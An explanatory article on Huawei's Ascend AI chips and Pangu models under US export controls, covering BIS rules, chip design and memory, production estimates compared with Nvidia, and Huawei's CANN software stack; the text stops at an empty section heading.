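# Huawei's Ascend AI chips and Pangu models under US export controls

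## Huawei and the US export rules aimed at it

Huawei Technologies is a Chinese company based in Shenzhen that makes telephone networks, smartphones and computing equipment. Since 2018 it has also designed AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend, and since 2021 it has released a family of AI models called Pangu. The United States began restricting Huawei's access to American technology in 2019. It later extended the restrictions to the factories that could make Huawei's chips, the memory those chips need, and the foreign chips, especially those of the American company Nvidia, that Huawei's Chinese customers would otherwise buy.

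Ren Zhengfei founded Huawei in 1987 to sell telephone exchanges, and the company set up a chip design unit in 1991 because network equipment needs special-purpose circuits. That unit became a subsidiary, HiSilicon, in 2004 and later designed the processors in Huawei's phones. By 2018 Huawei was also building servers and running a cloud business, so it had the engineers to design an AI chip and a way to sell it. It announced the first Ascend chips that October. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made the larger one, the Ascend 910.

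### The parts of an AI chip

Neural networks spend most of their running time multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that specialises in this arithmetic and does many thousands of multiplications at once. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs because they descend from graphics processors. Huawei calls its accelerators neural processing units, or NPUs.

Huawei designs its chips and has them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. The foundry prints many copies of a design on a disc of silicon, then cuts the disc into pieces called dies. A finished chip, called a package, may hold several dies wired together. TSMC is the world's leading foundry, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), of Shanghai, is the leading one in China. Foundries label each generation of their process in nanometres, where a smaller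 number means more transistors in the same area.

A modern accelerator's package also contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory dies beside the compute dies. With ordinary memory, which is further away and delivers data too slowly, the arithmetic units would be idle much of the time.

How much a chip depends on its memory varies with the job. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and takes large clusters of chips weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model for users, in two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and the main limit is how fast it can do arithmetic. During decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and fetches the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so the main limit is memory bandwidth. A chip with fast arithmetic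 but low memory bandwidth can therefore be adequate for prefill and bad at decode.

### The Entity List and the loss of TSMC

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, put Huawei on its Entity List on 16 May 2019. Anyone sending US-controlled goods, software or technology to an organisation on that list needs a licence. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) relied on a 13-count indictment in New York, which accused Huawei of knowingly causing American goods, technology and banking services to reach Iran without a licence, and of conspiring to obstruct the Treasury office that runs the Iran sanctions. None of the stated grounds concerned AI. Huawei pleaded not guilty. It also objected that the listing was in no one's interest and would make American suppliers lose business and jobs.

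The entry covered Huawei and 68 of its affiliates, including HiSilicon, in 26 destinations. BIS reasoned that Huawei would otherwise use the affiliates to get round the listing. The licence requirement applied to every item under the US export regulations, with no licence exceptions, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. A few days later BIS (2019) issued a temporary general licence that let suppliers keep supporting existing networks and phones until it lapsed in August 2020. BIS added 46 more affiliates to the list in August 2019 and another 38 a year later.

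Huawei lost American components and software, including the programs engineers use to lay out chips, but TSMC could still make HiSilicon's chips in Taiwan. US export law covered goods from the United States and foreign goods with enough American content, which for China generally meant more than a quarter of their value. TSMC's Taiwanese wafers fell below that share.

BIS removed that possibility in May 2020 through the foreign direct product rule. The rule extends US control to foreign-made goods that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant whose major equipment is itself a direct product of such technology or software. BIS wrote a version for Huawei alone. From 15 May, a foundry anywhere in the world that used such equipment to make chips designed by Huawei or a listed affiliate needed a US licence to ship them. Every advanced foundry uses such equipment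 because American companies dominate several steps of chipmaking. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after 15 May, and its shipments to Huawei ended in mid-September, when the grace period for chips already in production expired.

Huawei could still have bought finished chips designed by other companies. In August 2020 BIS extended the rule to foreign-made items of any design, if they were made with the listed American technology or equipment and the seller knew that they would go into a Huawei product or that Huawei was a party to the sale. This cut Huawei off from standard phone processors and South Korean memory. Huawei called the May change "arbitrary and pernicious" and said it threatened the whole industry. Of the rules in this section, those from 2020 probably hurt the Ascend business most, because they forced Huawei to find a manufacturer in China when no Chinese foundry was near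 TSMC's level.

### Controls on China as a whole

In October 2022 BIS extended its restrictions from Huawei to all of China, requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to any buyer there, and to send the tools for making advanced chips. A year later BIS revised the chip rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and the tool rules in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

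The 2022 chip rule had two tests, one for arithmetic speed and one for the speed of a chip's links to other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the links and selling the altered chips in China. The 2023 revision dropped the test on links and kept the one on arithmetic, which now has the name total processing performance (TPP). It is the peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in the calculation:

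TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations, as they do in manufacturers' data sheets. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The H100 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives nearly the same TPP. The formula includes the bit length so that a maker cannot change a chip's score much by quoting a different number format. If formats give different results, the highest one is used.

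The 2023 rule set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800. The H100 has more than three times that. Huawei's recent Ascend 950DT also exceeds the threshold, with a TPP of about 8,000 based on about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A further test divides TPP by die area and covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre. The original Ascend 910 performs 256 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,096. That is below the main threshold, but its compute die measures about 456 square millimetres, so its density is about 9, above the 5.92 limit.

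American export limits can apply to Chinese chips because the 2022 rules added another foreign direct product rule, this one for advanced computing. A chip above the limits comes under US control even if a foreign foundry makes it, as long as American technology or equipment was used to make it. A Chinese designer therefore cannot have such a chip made at TSMC without a licence, even if the designer has never been on the Entity List.

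The tool controls affected Huawei through its manufacturer. They covered equipment for making processors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and below, and they required Americans to have a licence to help Chinese plants make such chips. SMIC had been Huawei's obvious alternative to TSMC and had been on the Entity List since December 2020. It now lost access to new machines and to much of the servicing for the ones it had. The chip controls, however, gave Huawei customers, because Chinese companies that could no longer buy an H100 had a reason to consider an Ascend, which they would earlier have ignored. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has since loosened the chip controls somewhat by providing for case-by-case review of some Nvidia-class sales to China.

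In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking equipment, and added new foreign direct product rules. BIS said the measures were meant to impair the ability of certain countries and companies to make advanced chips. The HBM control applies to stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area, which included all HBM then in production. It covers memory made in South Korea as well as in the United States.

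Huawei had legally needed a licence to buy foreign HBM since August 2020, but other Chinese companies could buy it without one. The 2024 rule extended the licence requirement to all of China, which made it much harder for Huawei to get HBM through third parties, though Huawei had built up a stockpile by then.

TSMC's customers were another such channel, as dies that TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo ended up in Ascend chips. In January 2025 BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out new checks for foundries and packaging companies. A foundry often sees only a chip's layout and has to rely on the customer to say what the chip is and who will receive it. BIS now presumes that any processor from the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below is a controlled AI chip unless shown otherwise.

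*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, describes three ways the presumption could be rebutted. The designer could hold approved or authorised status with the US government. Otherwise, either the foundry or one of 24 approved packaging companies could verify that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors; an H100 has 80 billion. The transistor count is a crude measure, but a foundry or packager can check it on the physical chip without relying on the designer's account of its use.

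### Why using an Ascend chip can break US law

The rules described so far apply to suppliers to Huawei or China, but on 13 May 2025 BIS issued guidance on using Huawei's own chips. It first announced that "using Huawei Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates U.S. export controls". BIS soon replaced that sentence with a milder one alerting industry to the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models. The guidance itself named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D.

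The legal argument starts from the premise that an advanced chip from a Chinese designer was very likely designed with American software, made with equipment that depends on American technology, or both. In that case, the foreign direct product rules put the chip under US control even if it never left China. Its maker then needed a US licence to deliver it to Huawei, and BIS thought it likely that the maker had none. General Prohibition Ten makes it unlawful to buy, sell, move, finance, service or use an item under US control while knowing that somebody broke the export rules in connection with it.

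The prohibition depends on someone "knowing" of a violation. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, so by publishing the guidance BIS made it harder for a company to claim not to know where its Ascend chips came from. The first wording said that every use of the chips was illegal, which omitted the knowledge requirement. The presumption that violations are likely is a weaker claim. BIS also said that it would not pursue companies that obtained the chips only to analyse or test them.

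China's commerce ministry replied that the new wording had not changed the substance of the measure, which it called unilateral bullying. It added that any organisation or person helping to carry out the measure might be violating China's law against foreign sanctions. A multinational with offices in China therefore risks breaking US rules if it uses Ascend chips and Chinese law if it refuses them on American instructions. A Chinese company with no American business or staff faces much less risk from BIS, so the guidance hinders Huawei's exports more than its domestic sales.

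### The suspended rule on subsidiaries

BIS adds affiliates to the Entity List one by one, and a company can set up new ones faster than officials can list them. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to address this, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) calls the 50% Affiliates Rule. It would automatically extend the restrictions on a listed company to any business at least half owned by listed companies. This would cover every majority-owned Huawei subsidiary that BIS has not named.

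The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. China also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months from 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Its commerce ministry presented this as carrying out what the two governments had agreed in trade talks. As of early December, an unlisted Huawei subsidiary does not come under the Entity List merely because Huawei owns it, but a supplier that knows it is selling to Huawei through the subsidiary still needs a licence.

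### The rule of November 2026

The newest rule deals with computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. These companies already needed a licence to buy controlled chips for a data centre in, say, Malaysia, because BIS requires one if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* describes guidance in which BIS restated this requirement. The rules left a gap for renting, which the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export. BIS reaffirmed that opinion in 2014. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on Nvidia chips in another country without bringing any of them into China.

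Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required suppliers to obtain a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A data centre that starts to serve such companies after its chips have arrived also needs a licence, and one that was already serving them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or videos to users are exempt.

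According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 760 H100 chips at 15,832 TPP each. This is enough to run many models for users, but far fewer than the many thousands of chips companies use to train the largest models. The rule adds together data centres that share resources and balance their loads as a single system, so splitting the work among linked sites does not avoid the threshold.

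The same rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be passed on. American-owned buyers are exempt but have reporting duties. The rule also narrows the ways to rebut the foundry presumption. A designer can no longer rely on a transistor count from the foundry or an approved packager if it or its ultimate parent is located in one of those five countries, China or certain other countries of concern. Such a designer can rebut the presumption only through approved or authorised status. According to 이, the purpose is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a shell company in Southeast Asia that divides an AI chip into parts below the transistor limit and has a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them.

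Lastly, BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan to license AI chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept one part that matters for Huawei, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which is set out in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*. A controlled chip made with American technology therefore remains under US jurisdiction wherever it is sent.

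The November rule changes little in Huawei's own legal position. The company has been on the Entity List for seven years, and no foundry outside China could lawfully make its chips even before the presumption became harder to rebut. The foundry change adds protection against front companies. The data-centre licence applies to chip suppliers and data-centre operators, and through them affects Chinese AI developers, who are Huawei's potential customers. A developer that used to rent several thousand Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia now depends on BIS granting a licence, or has to find the computing power in China, where Huawei is a leading supplier. The rule may well increase demand for Ascend chips while the earlier rules still limit how many Huawei can get made.

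BIS justifies the measure by warning that China's military and intelligence services could use large amounts of computing power for purposes including better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule aims to keep companies from avoiding the existing chip controls by using data centres in third countries. Two days before the rule took effect, EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that the Chinese commerce ministry had warned of countermeasures if Washington acted unilaterally on remote access. BIS is accepting comments on the measure until 19 January 2027, nine days after the suspension of the affiliates rule is due to end.

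## The Ascend chips: design, memory and production numbers

The 2019 Ascend 910 is the only Huawei data-centre AI chip that TSMC made openly. After the 2020 rules took effect, Huawei had to get its dies and memory by other routes, which shaped the design of every later chip.

The 910B followed in 2022. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, die photographs show that its compute die has an area of 666 square millimetres, against 456 for the 910, but only 25 processor cores instead of 32. The 910C, which began shipping in volume in 2025, has two such dies in one package. The 950 of 2026 has two smaller dies and comes in two versions with different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems and the 950DT for decode and training.

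The table gives speeds in trillions of operations per second. The Ascend speeds are Huawei's own figures.

| Chip | Foundry | Compute dies | 16-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 (2019) | TSMC | 1 × 456 mm² | 256 | – | 32 GB | 1.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 910B (2022) | TSMC, SMIC | 1 × 666 mm² | 320 | – | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C (2025) | TSMC, SMIC | 2 × 666 mm² | about 780 | – | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
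| Ascend 950PR (2026) | SMIC | 2 × about 400 mm² | 486 | 1,784 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT (2026) | SMIC | 2 × about 400 mm² | 547 | 2,007 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | TSMC | 1 × 814 mm² | 989 | – | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | TSMC | 2 × about 800 mm² | about 2,250 | 13,500 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |

At 16 bits, the 950DT is about 30% slower than the 910C, because it has 40% less compute silicon. Its gains come from 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, which the 910C does not support. Even at 4 bits, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT. The research group Epoch AI finds that if a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, the B300 offers about 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

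### The matrix unit

An Ascend die contains a few dozen copies of a block called the AI Core. Huawei's *Basic Architecture* lists three kinds of compute unit in each core: a Cube Unit for multiplying matrices, a Vector Unit for working on rows of numbers, and a Scalar Unit. The Cube Unit performs most of the computation. It has one small buffer for the left-hand matrix and another for the right-hand one, and can access a third buffer that collects the results, according to Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 300x*.

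In the design Huawei presented in 2019, the Cube Unit multiplies two 16 × 16 matrices every clock cycle. The result has 256 entries, and each takes 16 multiply-add pairs, for a total of 4,096. Counting each pair as two operations, 32 cores running at about 1 gigahertz perform 32 × 4,096 × 2 × 10⁹, or roughly 260 trillion, operations per second, close to the 256 trillion in the table. The unit is efficient because it uses each number 16 times after loading it.

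The Vector Unit handles the steps between matrix multiplications, such as turning raw scores into probabilities. In the generation that includes the 910B and 910C, the matrix and vector units are separate cores that exchange data through the chip's global memory, according to Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 220x*. A language model switches between matrix and vector operations in every layer, so programmers have to schedule these transfers carefully or one core will sit idle waiting for the other.

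Huawei made the 950 easier to program. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in his speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025) that the chip would read memory in 128-byte pieces instead of 512-byte ones, which wastes less bandwidth when a program needs small, scattered items. The 950 can also run many small threads in parallel, as Nvidia's chips do, which should make it easier to adapt programs written for them.

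### Foreign dies and foreign memory

For some time analysts assumed that SMIC made the 910B. Then the Canadian firm TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, identified TSMC as the maker of a 910B die. heise online's *Surprise* reported that Huawei and TSMC said they had done no business with each other since September 2020.

The dies had come through Sophgo, which ordered them from TSMC as its own. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. Epoch AI puts the purchases at roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* puts the number of dies at two million, while *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts it at more than 2.9 million. That would be enough for over 1.4 million 910Cs if no dies were lost in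 packaging.

Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights later took apart several 910Cs and found TSMC dies in them too, along with an older generation of high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Both South Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls. The teardown is good evidence that Huawei was using foreign parts in 2025, but a few samples cannot show what share of all 910Cs contained them.

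Huawei got most of its foreign memory before the HBM controls took effect. The US announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December, but the press had been predicting them for months. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 11.4 million stacks of HBM to China, including 7 million in the weeks between announcement and enforcement. Including shipments from other suppliers, China received about 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910C chips at eight stacks each.

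Some HBM also arrived after the deadline. Patel and colleagues allege that two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with HBM attached to non-working chips, from which buyers could recover it. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that this trade had stopped, though other channels might exist.

### Why the 950 has smaller dies

With the TSMC dies running out, Huawei had to design the 950 for SMIC. Every manufacturing process leaves some defects on the wafer, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is

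yield = exp(−area × defect density)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip, assuming that 70% of its dies are good. The defect density is then −ln(0.70) / 137, or about 0.0026 per mm². At that density, about 18% of 665 mm² dies would be good, compared with 35% of 400 mm² dies.

The smaller dies have a further advantage, because more of them fit on a wafer. Ignoring losses at the edge, a 300-millimetre wafer fits 106 of the large dies, of which about 19 would be good, or 177 of the small ones, of which about 62 would be good. One wafer would therefore supply 9 two-die packages of the old size or 31 of the new.

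The 70% is an assumption, and SMIC's real yield may be quite different. The formula also counts any chip with a defect as lost, whereas Huawei can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip. A complete 950 has 36 matrix cores, but Huawei sells the 950PR with 32 or 28. Switching off cores saves more large dies than small ones, so the benefit of shrinking the die is probably less than the formula suggests.

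### Why the 950PR does without HBM

Huawei describes the 950PR's memory, HiBL 1.0, as a low-cost HBM of its own design. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones. The evidence is indirect. A purported photograph of the chip shows memory modules too far from the compute dies to be HBM, and the bandwidth is half that of the 910C for the same capacity. The timing also fits, because CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was producing plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM when the 950PR went into mass production in early 2026.

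Slow memory has little effect on prefill but slows decode a great deal. A 950PR takes 80 milliseconds to read its full 128 GB, while a 950DT reads 144 GB in 36 milliseconds. If its memory were full of parameters needed for every token, a 950PR could therefore do at most about 12 decoding steps a second, and a 950DT about 28. By splitting the 950 into two versions, Huawei could save its scarce HBM for the work that needs it.

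### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, based on the memory available for each type. To compare chips of different speeds, it converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion. By this measure, a 950 counts as about 0.51 of an H100 and a 910C as about 0.79.

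| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia is expected to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to about 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total is under 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the figure reaches 6%.

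The 910C figure depends on how much of the memory stockpile is left. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes at 16 GB per stack. It calculates that the chips Huawei had already built used up about 122 million, including memory lost in faulty packages. The remaining 45 million or so are enough for 280,000 910Cs at 128 GB each, allowing for a 20% loss in packaging. The other 150,000 come from assuming that smuggled memory went into 910Cs in 2025, which left more of the stockpile for 2026.

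The smuggling figure is one of the weakest parts of the estimate. Epoch AI treats unusual rises in the two distributors' revenue as HBM sales, converts them at an assumed $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. The 750,000 950PRs, half of all the units, come from a press report of Huawei's plans. For the number of 950DTs with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its planned HBM capacity only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the figure to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

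Epoch AI also assumes that memory, rather than the supply of compute dies, limits production. Patel and colleagues agree, and expected SMIC to have ample capacity by the end of 2025. But Huawei's Richard Yu said that China's advanced chip capacity could not meet demand for phone chips and AI chips at the same time, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). If he is right, the 1.5 million figure may be too high.

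None of these doubts seems large enough to change the comparison with Nvidia much. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips of every type, it would have less than 8% of Nvidia's computing power. Huawei is also far behind by memory bandwidth, with its 1.5 million chips equal to about 1.15 million H100s, or between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's output.

Other published counts differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Patel and colleagues called that figure far too low and estimated 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Confusing dies with packages could explain a factor of two at most, so the two estimates disagree about production itself. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 for 2025 relies on some of the same SemiAnalysis data, so it adds little independent support.

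The production figures for 2026 appear to agree largely because they use different units. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. The 1.6 million is close to Epoch AI's 1.5 million, but Epoch AI's figure counts packages, which would need 3 million dies. The 910Cs in Huawei's plan would use 1.2 million dies, at two each. The remaining 400,000 dies would make 200,000 to 400,000 more chips, for a total of 800,000 to 1 million packages.

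Huawei does not publish production figures, but it says it has shipped more than 1,000 SuperPoDs, machines that each combine many chips, to over 370 customers (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). If each had the full 384 chips, that would be about 384,000 910Cs since March 2025. This fits the higher estimates better than Kessler's, though Huawei did not give the machines' sizes and also sells the chip in smaller servers. Weak demand does not seem to be limiting sales, since Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that no 910Cs were left to buy.

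### Joining weak chips into large systems

A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers divide it among many, which must exchange partial results at every layer. Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them over a fast network. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, whereas Nvidia's NVL72 links 72 GPUs in one rack. Each Ascend chip can send about 400 gigabytes per second to the others, even when all of them transmit at once, compared with 900 for an NVL72 GPU.

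Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, measured how fast CloudMatrix384 runs DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many sub-networks called experts and uses only a few for each token. The researchers, from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, spread the experts over 320 dies, with one expert on each. Using 8-bit integers, they reached 6,688 tokens per second per chip in prefill and 1,943 in decode, with less than 50 milliseconds between a user's tokens in decode. When they lowered that limit to 15 milliseconds, decode fell to 538 tokens per second per chip.

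These results were better than published ones for Nvidia's H100 and H800, relative to each chip's peak arithmetic speed. They show that a 384-chip system can use its hardware well for at least one important model after Huawei has tuned the software. They do not cover training, and other developers may not get the same speed.

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is much larger, with up to 8,192 950DTs. At this size Huawei can no longer give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. It connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight groups through a further layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have short, fast links, while traffic between distant chips passes through shared switches that may be congested. Huawei's bandwidth figure of about 1 terabyte per second in each direction is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and a distant chip may not receive it that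 fast.

Performance therefore depends on whether the software can keep most of the traffic between nearby chips. Bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other, would be a useful test, but Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published it. Xu said that the SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144, which Nvidia now calls the Rubin NVL72. This figure compares peak speeds, and by Huawei's count the SuperPoD needs 57 times as many processors to reach it.

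Huawei said in September 2026 that 950 SuperPoDs were in commercial use, but did not give their sizes. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reported on 20 November that the first 950DT cluster, costing about $150 million, had started operating the week before.

### The roadmap and LogicFolding

In 2025 Huawei planned to release the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of 2027 and the 970 a year later, doubling computing power each time. On 17 September 2026 it brought the 960 forward and split it into two versions, the 960DT, due in the first quarter of 2027, and the 960PR, due in the third. The 960DT has 288 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes per second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Huawei also presented a 4,096-chip SuperPoD for the 960. TechNode's *Huawei unveils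 what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that its peak 8-bit speed is 8 million trillion operations per second, the same as that of the Atlas 950, which uses twice as many chips.

Epoch AI wrote its analysis before Huawei changed the dates, and expected the 960 in late 2027. The new schedule reduces how long Huawei's individual chips trail Nvidia's, but it may not raise the total computing power Huawei produces. A 960DT with twice the speed and twice the memory of a 144 GB 950DT provides the same computing power per gigabyte. As long as HBM supply limits production, Huawei could make only half as many of them.

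That limit should ease as CXMT expands. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of HBM would rise from 2.7 to 9 times Huawei's, partly because TSMC fits about twice as many transistors into a given area as SMIC. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

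Huawei's long-term answer to SMIC's lower density is LogicFolding, which stacks logic dies on top of each other. The transistors stay the same size, but two layers hold up to twice as many in the same area, and signals can take a short vertical path instead of a long wire across the die. Huawei is trying this first on its Kirin phone chips. For the 2026 model, it reports 54% more transistors per unit of area and either 41% less power or a 13% higher clock speed, depending on the voltage. Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026) reported in October that the 2027 Kirin was already in testing.

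A large AI chip is much harder to stack than a phone chip. If Huawei bonds whole wafers together, it cannot pick out the good dies first, and both dies in a stack have to work. With the yields in the earlier example, 49% of two-layer phone chips would work, but only 12% of stacks made from 400 mm² dies would, before counting bonding failures. An AI chip also produces hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps 10 watts for a phone chip.

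The first Ascend with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly also stack dies, using a much denser TSMC process. US controls let Huawei's partners buy most of the bonding machines for two-layer chips, but restrict the tools for filling the vertical connections with copper and some of those for etching them. Epoch AI expects these limits to matter most when Huawei tries to raise yields and to stack three or more layers.

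## Training the Pangu models on Ascend

Software affects how much of a chip's speed a developer gets. Getting that speed is hardest when training on thousands of chips at once. Huawei has published several papers on training its Pangu models with Ascend chips, and they contain the most detailed public measurements of how well this works.

### From model to chip

A developer describes a model in a framework, a software library in which a layer of a neural network takes a few lines of code. The framework works out which calculations the model needs, including those that adjust the parameters during training. A compiler then merges and reorders these calculations and plans where to store the data in memory. Kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, do the arithmetic. Engineers write the most important kernels by hand, because a chip's speed depends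 on how well the kernels keep its matrix units supplied with data. A communication library moves results between chips.

MindSpore is Huawei's counterpart to PyTorch, the framework most AI developers use. CANN, the counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, supplies everything below the framework: the compiler, the kernels, a language for writing new kernels, and the communication library. Huawei also provides an adapter that connects PyTorch to CANN, so developers can use Ascend chips without learning MindSpore.

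Ordinary PyTorch code needs few changes to move from Nvidia to Ascend, because the adapter passes each operation to the matching CANN kernel. That kernel is sometimes slow or missing. Large models often run fast because they use kernels written specifically for CUDA, and engineers have to rewrite these for Ascend, check that the results match to within rounding error, and tune them. Epoch AI considers CANN far less mature than CUDA and thinks Ascend chips probably achieve less in practice than their H100-equivalent figures.

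Moving a CUDA kernel to the 910 series usually means redesigning it. A CUDA programmer writes the steps for one thread, which handles one or a few numbers, and the GPU runs thousands of threads at once. This is called SIMT, for "single instruction, multiple threads". On the 910 series, the programmer writes instructions for a whole row of numbers and has to copy each block of data into the core's buffers and back. The 950 also supports SIMT, so a CUDA kernel can keep more of its original structure. It still needs translating and tuning, and matrix multiplications still go through the Cube Unit.

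In August 2025 Huawei also announced that it would open CANN's source code, but only the interfaces of its compiler. With the source, developers can find out why a kernel is slow and fix it without waiting for Huawei. But opening the code does not give CANN the many libraries that others have written for CUDA. The Pangu models described below predate both changes.

### The early models

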